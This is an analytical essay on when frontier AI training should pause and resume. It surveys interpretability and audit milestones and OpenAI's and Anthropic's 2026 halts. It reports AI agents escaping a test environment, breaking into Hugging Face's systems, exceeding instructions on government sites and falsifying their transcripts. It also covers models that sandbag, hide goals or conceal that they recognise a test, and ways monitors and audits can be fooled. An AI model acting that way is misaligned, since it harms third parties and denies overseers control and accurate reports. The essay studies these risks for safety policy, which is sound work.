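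"Most" is also a weak standard when one flaw can cause a disaster. If a model has ten serious flaws and a scan has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The scan might also find most flaws overall while detecting flattery well and concealed goals badly.

Interpretability has already caught some problems that tests of behaviour missed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden recognition that it was being tested. A serious incident in July 2026 suggests that interpretability is far from routine use elsewhere. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They relied mainly on about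 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI told them it was no longer available.

A dangerous model could pass such a scan if its flaw is one the tool misses. Developers could also spoil the test by training a model directly to produce clean scans, because the model might lose the internal signs of a problem but keep the problem. Repeatedly scanning and adjusting a model during training would have the same effect more slowly. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei recommended that developers treat interpretability like a hidden exam, so that it remains an independent check on training.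 A conditional stop would increase the temptation to train against the scan, because a developer that fails can't proceed until it passes. The judge would have to limit attempts or keep some scanning methods secret from the people who train the model.

### Explaining a stated share of the computation

A rule could instead require researchers to explain, say, 95% of what a model computes. One way to measure this is to replace part of the model's internal activity with a reconstruction built only from features researchers have identified, and see how much worse the model performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, running with a reconstruction from 16 million features, performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power.

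Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, gives a much more hopeful estimate in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers came to believe in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, which people must untangle before they can study anything. Cammarata thinks that most of the apparent tangles came from poor network designs and weak tools. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable by its most generous measure.

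The two results measure different things, which makes it hard to write a percentage into a rule. Cammarata counts neurons whose role a person can recognise, and he warns that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activity and on what counts as a single role. The GPT-4 result measures how much of the model's performance an explanation preserves. Even knowing the main role of every neuron would not show how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

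*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) also points out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report the uncertainty. An auditor could start by running the same method on an untrained network and disregarding any score that the untrained network matches.

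Understanding 97% of a model could still leave a harmful goal undetected, even if the 97% were measured well. In a model with a million neurons, the other 3% is 30,000 neurons, and a harmful goal that the model seldom acts on might need few of them. The rule would have to specify which computations people must understand as well as how many, and researchers can't yet identify the computations behind a goal they haven't found.

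### Predicting behaviour before training

Evan Hubinger's 2023 proposal for understanding-based evaluations would test the developer's knowledge instead of the model's behavior. A developer that understood its training process should be able to predict what kind of model the process would produce. The developer could write down its predictions before training, and an outside judge could score them afterward. To be useful, the predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming the new model will behave like the last one, and they would have to cover situations where the answer isn't obvious.

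This milestone fits a ban on further training better than the other three, which involve examining a model that already exists. Understanding the current model may reveal little about a stronger successor. Developers could build a record of successful predictions on small models and on repeated training runs at the permitted size, then use the same method to argue that the next step is safe.

They seem to be a long way from it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), has changed its priorities for this reason. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that its evaluations of present models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now mainly studies how trends such as longer training tasks and greater awareness of context shape behaviour. Its central questions are whether future models will have misaligned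 preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail. A developer would need to answer both before making the predictions Hubinger had in mind. Lindsey's team also wants to anticipate how training will affect alignment, but this is still a research aim.

An unsafe model could pass if the developer predicted its usual behaviour correctly but missed something rare. It could also pass by behaving as predicted whenever it recognised that the judge was scoring it. The predictions would therefore have to cover the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and checking the predictions about its internal workings would require some of the interpretability tools that the other milestones need.

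### Finding a planted flaw

In a blind audit, one group deliberately gives a model a flaw, and other groups who don't know what it is try to find it. This is the easiest of the four milestones to score because the organisers know what the flaw is.

In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built a model whose hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its aim. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim rather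 than a list of habits.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its internals and training data, and they succeeded using sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing the flaw, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model questions and read its answers. The comparison can't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had training documents that more or less described the flaw. A model that picked up a bad goal by accident wouldn't have such documents in its training data.

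A newer tool partly answers this objection. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model. One describes the original model's internal activity at a given moment in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more information. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than with others, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. An auditor might also worry that the model writing the descriptions starts out as a copy of the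 model under investigation.

Auditors do much worse at detecting models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Behavioural tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, showed more promise, but the first team could mislead them too. Training an underperforming model on even one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models, which produced false alarms. This is especially worrying for a conditional stop, because a model that hides its abilities could prevent the trigger from working at all.

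One audit, however well designed, gives little evidence of how often a method fails. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than one planted flaw in twenty, researchers would need about 59 audits in a row without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. They would also need to include some healthy models, so that a team couldn't succeed by always reporting a problem. This is realistic, particularly now that AI agents can carry out audits. The main uncertainty would be whether planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident. An unsafe model could pass because its flaw was a kind nobody had thought to plant.

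### Nanda's doubts about finding deception

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, and perhaps the only one. In 2025 he argued against both views. Researchers can't show that deception is absent from a model, he argued, with tools that miss parts of the model and describe others inaccurately. Deception may not correspond to any single pattern they could search for, and a sufficiently capable model might come to think in ways the tools can't capture. Nanda did not believe that tests of outward behaviour could provide high reliability either. He recommended combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

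Amodei makes the main argument on the other side in his essay, which is that behaviour is an especially poor guide to deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Henry makes a similar point about the July incident, in which the agents looked for ways to edit their own transcripts. Reading a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey's evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative adds to the case for reading internal activity.

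If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers could study the network directly instead of through an approximation and might also avoid many of the errors that Nanda attributes to current tools, but they would still have the problem of proving that something is absent.

These replies are good reasons to use interpretability more, and Nanda would accept most of them, but they don't show that a clean scan should be enough to restart scaling. As one safeguard among several, interpretability is useful even if it catches only half the problems the others miss. A developer that restarted based on a scan alone would need the scan to be right nearly every time.

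### Alignment milestones and tests that models recognise

A rule could require evidence that a model is aligned without specifying interpretability or any other method. Three candidates already exist in some form.

| Milestone | How to measure it | How near it is | How an unsafe model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores on safety tests | Standard questions about refusals, truthfulness and harm | Developers can run these tests now | It recognises the tests and behaves well in them |
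| Very few serious violations in real use | A model checks real conversations against the developer's published principles | A long-term aim at Anthropic, with no date | It commits violations that the checking model can't detect, or waits for a better opportunity |
| Repair of known failures | Researchers lower the measured rate of each failure on a list | AI agents have made progress on ten failures in small models | Its failure isn't on the list, or the repair doesn't work on stronger models |

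Test scores are easy to collect but contain less information than their number suggests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models, using statistical methods developed to measure ability from exam questions. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. A model that passes all eight has therefore passed far fewer than eight independent tests, and none of the three factors directly measures whether it has a hidden goal.

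Test recognition weakens the evidence further. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in one test out of ten when it doesn't recognise the test, and an aligned model never misbehaves. If the misaligned model never recognises a test, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a perfect record would be excellent evidence of alignment.

If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only one test out of 200 on average, and its chance of a perfect record over 100 tests rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case, an evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was misaligned should still put the chance at about 13% after 100 clean results. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, and if the model recognised every test they wouldn't help at all.

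Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool on it and found cases where it believed it was being tested but did not say so. Developers can make tests more realistic, or suppress the internal signal for test recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but suppression works only on signals that researchers have found. An alignment milestone based on behaviour therefore still depends on interpretability, though for a narrower job than a full scan.

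Evidence from real use avoids the artificial setting, but it might miss the most dangerous failures. Anthropic wants serious violations of Claude's Constitution to be rare in real conversations, or to occur only when a user deliberately breaks the safeguards. It limits this aim to violations that Claude itself could detect, and a model that was hiding something would have no reason to report it when checking its own conversations.

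Success with current models may also be weak evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future systems. If that is right, a developer might meet an alignment milestone with its current model, resume scaling in good faith, and encounter the real difficulty in its next model.

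### Repairing ten failures in small models

AI systems could shorten the wait by doing much of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave this work to AI agents at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that agents can speed up some safety research once people have defined the problem and found a way to score it.

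It doesn't show that the methods would work on much larger models, which may fail in other ways or learn to hide their failures. A method may also reduce a measured failure without eliminating it, or improve the score while leaving the underlying tendency in place. Above all, people chose the ten failures and knew how to measure them, while a rule that waits for alignment is largely a precaution against failures that nobody has described yet.

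frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws a similar line through safety research as a whole. Some tasks have a numerical result that anyone can check, such as finding a planted flaw or making a model harder to trick. These suit AI agents, even agents that people don't fully trust. Others are hard to score, such as deciding which measures are worth improving, or whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. If agents handle the first kind of task, they will free people to work on the second. But a release condition for scaling depends heavily on whether safety techniques will work on smarter models, so automation may speed up much of the research and still leave the answer that the rule requires to human judgement.

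### Who could certify success

Someone would have to decide whether a milestone had been reached. The developer knows its model best but wants to resume training. Amodei offered a partial solution in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access to the company, similar to an employee's. Evaluators could then check the developer's account, but they would still lack an agreed standard for how much understanding or alignment is enough.

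If AI does most of the research, evaluators may also need AI to help them judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their comparison. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

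Random guessing would score 50% on average. With 92 pairs, luck often shifts a score by about 5 percentage points either way, so 60% is only modest evidence that the model had any skill. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

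Models can do well when experiments settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement on experiments with a measurable score, and the best model beat the human expert baseline. The contrast between the two studies fits frmsaul's distinction, but the tests differ in too many ways to show that measurability alone explains the contrast.

TASTE is only an indirect guide to certification, because choosing between proposals is a different task from judging finished research. It may also underrate the models, since it measures agreement with experts, and a model could disagree with them for good reasons that nobody can verify yet. But even on comparisons selected because researchers felt sure of their answers, another expert would disagree almost a quarter of the time. A panel asked to certify that scientists understood a frontier model would face a harder question, with billions of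 dollars depending on its answer.

The discussion stage in TASTE improved agreement, which suggests that such a panel should discuss its disagreements before voting. Blind audits would be the easiest for the panel to judge, since the organisers would know which models had flaws and what they were. The panel would still have to decide whether a method that finds planted flaws would also find those that training produces by accident.

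## OpenAI's two training halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice in 2026, once in the summer and once in September. It stated its conditions for restarting in a sentence or two, decided for itself when it had met them, and resumed most of the work within weeks.

### The summer halt

The first halt followed the mid-July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model.

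OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In this part of post-training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model often acts through tools while it learns, so it can escape during training.

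Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under tighter controls, and so did preparations to release Astra, OpenAI's next major model. The post doesn't mention stopping pretraining. As OpenAI built more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment work into them first.

OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause. An Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), reports that it began in July. OpenAI's August post describes the pause in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it only after it ended.

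The company was less clear about its reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026) and pointed to early evidence that Astra was unusually capable at cyberattacks. But that evidence led to a separate announcement on August 7. If the two-week pause began in July, the Hugging Face incident is the more likely trigger. OpenAI also later wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems.

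In its posts, OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

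The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point and didn't say what it was waiting for. It began releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra within about a week.

Before the restart, OpenAI rebuilt much of the environment where its models train. It isolated risky work more strictly, removed vulnerable shared services and cut back standing access. It also applied its alignment techniques at more stages of training and improved its reward models. Neither post mentions OpenAI having to discard or repeat any training.

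OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and flag anything suspicious for a more thorough automated investigation. If the investigation finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a small conditional stop, and to lift it, staff have to explain a single alert rather than the whole model.

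### The September halt

In September, a research model got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had paused training of its most capable models.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, attributes the halt to the network breach, as does later coverage. The announcement of the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, which made those incidents look like the cause.

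The halt may have begun earlier. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) dates it to September 20, but this is weak evidence because the piece is an automated summary of an article in The Verge. It also says that the halt covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the top models. This wide scope is more believable than the date, because KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company later resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. None of these reports describes an interruption to existing customer products, and they attribute the decision only to the company.

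OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding standard for the future, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework. It resumed training three days later, on October 1, and the accounts of the restart don't mention safety documentation of this kind.

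OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its training environment, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. After July it had closed many of the routes by which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. OpenAI patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and informed its suppliers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released updated versions. As in August, the published accounts describe rebuilt defences but no repeated training.

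The halt lasted 6 days from the announcement, or 11 if it began on September 20. OpenAI explained the restart three weeks later, on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders could not challenge the evidence before training resumed.

The day before that post, METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR also reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the review began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on internal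 use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning.

### Repairs that engineers could finish

OpenAI attached different conditions to different parts of its work.

| What waited | Condition OpenAI gave | How long it waited |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Harden and test the research environment, and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Assess behaviour, validate safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment" | Until August 28 |
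| Training of the most capable models in September | Confidence in additional safeguards | Until October 1 |
| Internet access during frontier training | Enough safeguards against unauthorised actions online | Still waiting on October 23 |

The conditions for ending the two general halts were mostly repairs. Engineers could list the connections to close and the monitors to install, then test the result by attacking it. This helps explain why both halts were short. They might have lasted much longer if OpenAI had first needed to understand why its models tried to leave their environments.

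As OpenAI described it in August, the condition for restarting the largest run was closer to a research milestone. But OpenAI never said how much evidence of alignment it needed, and it described the condition differently after restarting the run. According to its September post, it had held back larger runs while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment, and it restarted the large run once the new requirements were in place. Those requirements may have included better evidence of alignment. An outsider can't tell from what OpenAI published whether it met its original condition or replaced it with an easier one.

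OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra's alignment. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave models very hard tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its public safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, when an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the decision.

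These are large improvements on the failure that had just occurred, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Astra may have recognised the tests, and OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions. The figures are also for the Astra model OpenAI was about to release, while the larger runs it had held back were for future versions.

The repairs were incomplete. The September breach came within four weeks of the large run's restart, and OpenAI's agents found the weaknesses in the remaining services only then. Engineers can complete a list of repairs and still miss flaws that aren't on it. OpenAI has since concluded that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

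The ban on internet access during training depends more on research than any other part of OpenAI's response. The company justified it by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and gave no date for lifting it. Models can still train offline, so an indefinite ban disrupts development much less than an indefinite halt to all training would. The ban offers less protection once training ends, because a finished model may have internet access even if the alignment problem remains unsolved.

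### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures for either. A significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments at that time, so the disruption lasted longer than the two-week pause.

Astra's release was also delayed, but outsiders can't calculate by how much because OpenAI had not announced a release date. About a month passed between the August 7 warning and the start of the release. The precautions also affected users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

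Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, but the company hasn't published the total. Its clearest figure is for monitoring, which it estimated at about 20% of the inference computing power being monitored. Inference is the computation a model performs when it produces output, including during reinforcement learning. With a fixed supply of computing power, the extra 20% would leave room for about 17% less of the monitored work (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83) for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI also used a large but undisclosed amount of computing power on the agents that attacked its training environment in September.

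A rival that kept working at full speed might have gained about 25 days on OpenAI from the two general halts, if the second began on September 20. The estimate is rough because some of OpenAI's work continued during the halts, while its largest run was delayed for more than two weeks.

Anthropic, at least, had similar problems. In late July it disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to the Inquirer. Fortune (2026) reported that from April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It also built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. These measures probably slowed Anthropic's other work somewhat, which would have reduced OpenAI's loss.

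No rule obliged other companies to wait. In the week of the second halt, President Donald Trump told reporters that he rejected "putting on brakes" because the US was ahead of China. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had portrayed the August announcement as OpenAI giving way before Anthropic did. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

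### The "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had promised to pause in certain circumstances long before the Hugging Face incident. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the safeguards OpenAI must apply as its models become more dangerous. If a model reached "Critical", the highest level, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing that model's development to work on safeguards.

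OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

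On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. As with Anthropic's precautions in 2025, a lack of reassuring evidence was enough to trigger the response. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. This is a defensible reading of the promise, since the pause was meant to get safeguards in place. It also gave the company wide discretion, because it was still writing the requirements that work had to meet to continue.

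OpenAI published Astra's formal rating in a post on September 1. Astra had earned a perfect score on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, where it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then found that it could compromise a hardened browser and operating system. In the post, OpenAI confirmed that the condition for a pause had been met and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The large run had restarted four days earlier, and most of the pause was already over.

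The threshold would not have prevented the July incident. Neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems was rated "Critical", since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and Astra was the first model it designated "Critical". OpenAI had been running the two models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. A model below the threshold can evidently cause real damage when its containment fails, so a rule that stops training only at "Critical" can take effect too late. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it promised to revise.

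OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, "Critical" for cyber capability, and the model was publicly available by November. It isn't clear whether OpenAI held back any of the model's development because of the rating. For both models, OpenAI treated a "Critical" rating as allowing release if the safeguards were strong enough.

Outside evidence supports the two ratings. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result may overstate their ability to attack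 a real company. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards for the tests, so the findings don't show whether those safeguards were good enough to justify resuming training and releasing the models.

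## Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay held back the first stage of training a new model, which is closer to what supporters of a pause had asked for in 2023. OpenAI's halts earlier in the year had mainly interrupted reinforcement learning on existing models.

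Amodei explained the decision in a single paragraph of his November essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei added that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

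Anthropic's policy probably didn't require it to wait. The policy requires a delay if the company has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if every close competitor can make a strong safety case, and Amodei claimed neither. The delay seems to fit better with the sentence Anthropic added in April, saying it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### What waited and what continued

The delay applies to one large training run. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which had come out on November 9.

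Anthropic also restricted some models it had already trained. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and it held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the release pause as still in force on November 30. These restrictions may cost Anthropic sales sooner than the pretraining delay does, because a model that is ready for release could earn money immediately, while one that started pretraining in November would need months more work.

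Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the first group came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. If these employees stay in their new jobs, Anthropic's work on capabilities will also be slower after January, so the six-week delay understates the total slowdown.

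Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, and has built computing clusters with very tight access limits to make its models harder to steal. The number of fixes is weak evidence of how safe the weights now are, since that depends on how serious the weaknesses were and how many remain.

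### The standard for restarting

Anthropic does not appear to have published the higher standard. In his paragraph, Amodei compares it only with what the company had before, and the news reports on his essay mention no test, score or list of protections that the company must complete by January. Anthropic will also judge its own progress on safety, and Ortutay reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

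Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, the outside experts to whom it promised employee-like access in September. They may be able to check whether a written standard exists, when the company wrote it and whether anyone changed it as January approached. No published account of the delay describes them as having the power to hold up the training run.

Anthropic's roadmap sets a July deadline for its large programme of ordinary security improvements. If pretraining starts in January, the standard for restarting must require less than the whole programme, unless the company finishes it early. It is even harder to tell what alignment work the company could finish in time, because the October version of the roadmap has no dated alignment goal.

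The security half of the standard resembles OpenAI's repairs. The alignment half could be a research milestone or a modest improvement in the training process, which would take very different amounts of time. Anthropic announced a minimum delay of six weeks and expects to restart in January, so it presumably thinks it already knows how to make most of the improvements it wants.

The reports mention no clause that would let Anthropic start early if a rival pulled ahead. A company that sets its own standard privately hardly needs one, because it can decide for itself whether it has met the standard.

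### The 14-day wait before a model helps build its successors

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay for later models. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the rule as experimental.

The rule is a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Each generation would speed up work on the next, and people might have little time to notice that something had gone wrong. The compulsory wait delays each model's contribution to its successor, however quickly the rest of the work goes, and gives testers two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour before the model can affect the next one's code, data or training methods.

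The wait slows development more when the cycle between generations is shorter. If a company takes six months to go from one generation to the next, an extra two weeks lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI has cut the cycle to four weeks, the same wait lengthens it by 50%. These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because the previous model can keep doing research during the wait, and the company loses only the extra progress that the new model would have made. The rule therefore slows development little today but would slow it much more in a rapid acceleration, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most.

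In his legislative proposals, he recommends a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The company also decides which models advance the frontier, and the wait reportedly covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use a new model for safety research immediately.

Unlike most of the conditions that developers have proposed, the 14-day wait ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Anthropic can predict the cost almost exactly, but the wait will end even if two weeks of testing is too short to find a problem. The company could choose to wait longer in that case.

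Even a short limit affects something that Anthropic has told investors is central to its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the document Anthropic filed before listing its shares, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's main plan is to use AI to improve AI. By his account, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also took the filing to mean that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later the company announced two limits on itself alone, though both are small enough that it can keep competing.

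### Six weeks of lead

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thought their models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between the US companies. It is 23% of a six-month lead over China and 12% of a twelve-month lead. Amodei gave these gaps as the usual maximum, so the delay may use up a larger share of the actual lead.

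CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead left for alignment work when it most wants to pause. If its lead over the nearest rival is already that short, a six-week delay would put Anthropic behind.

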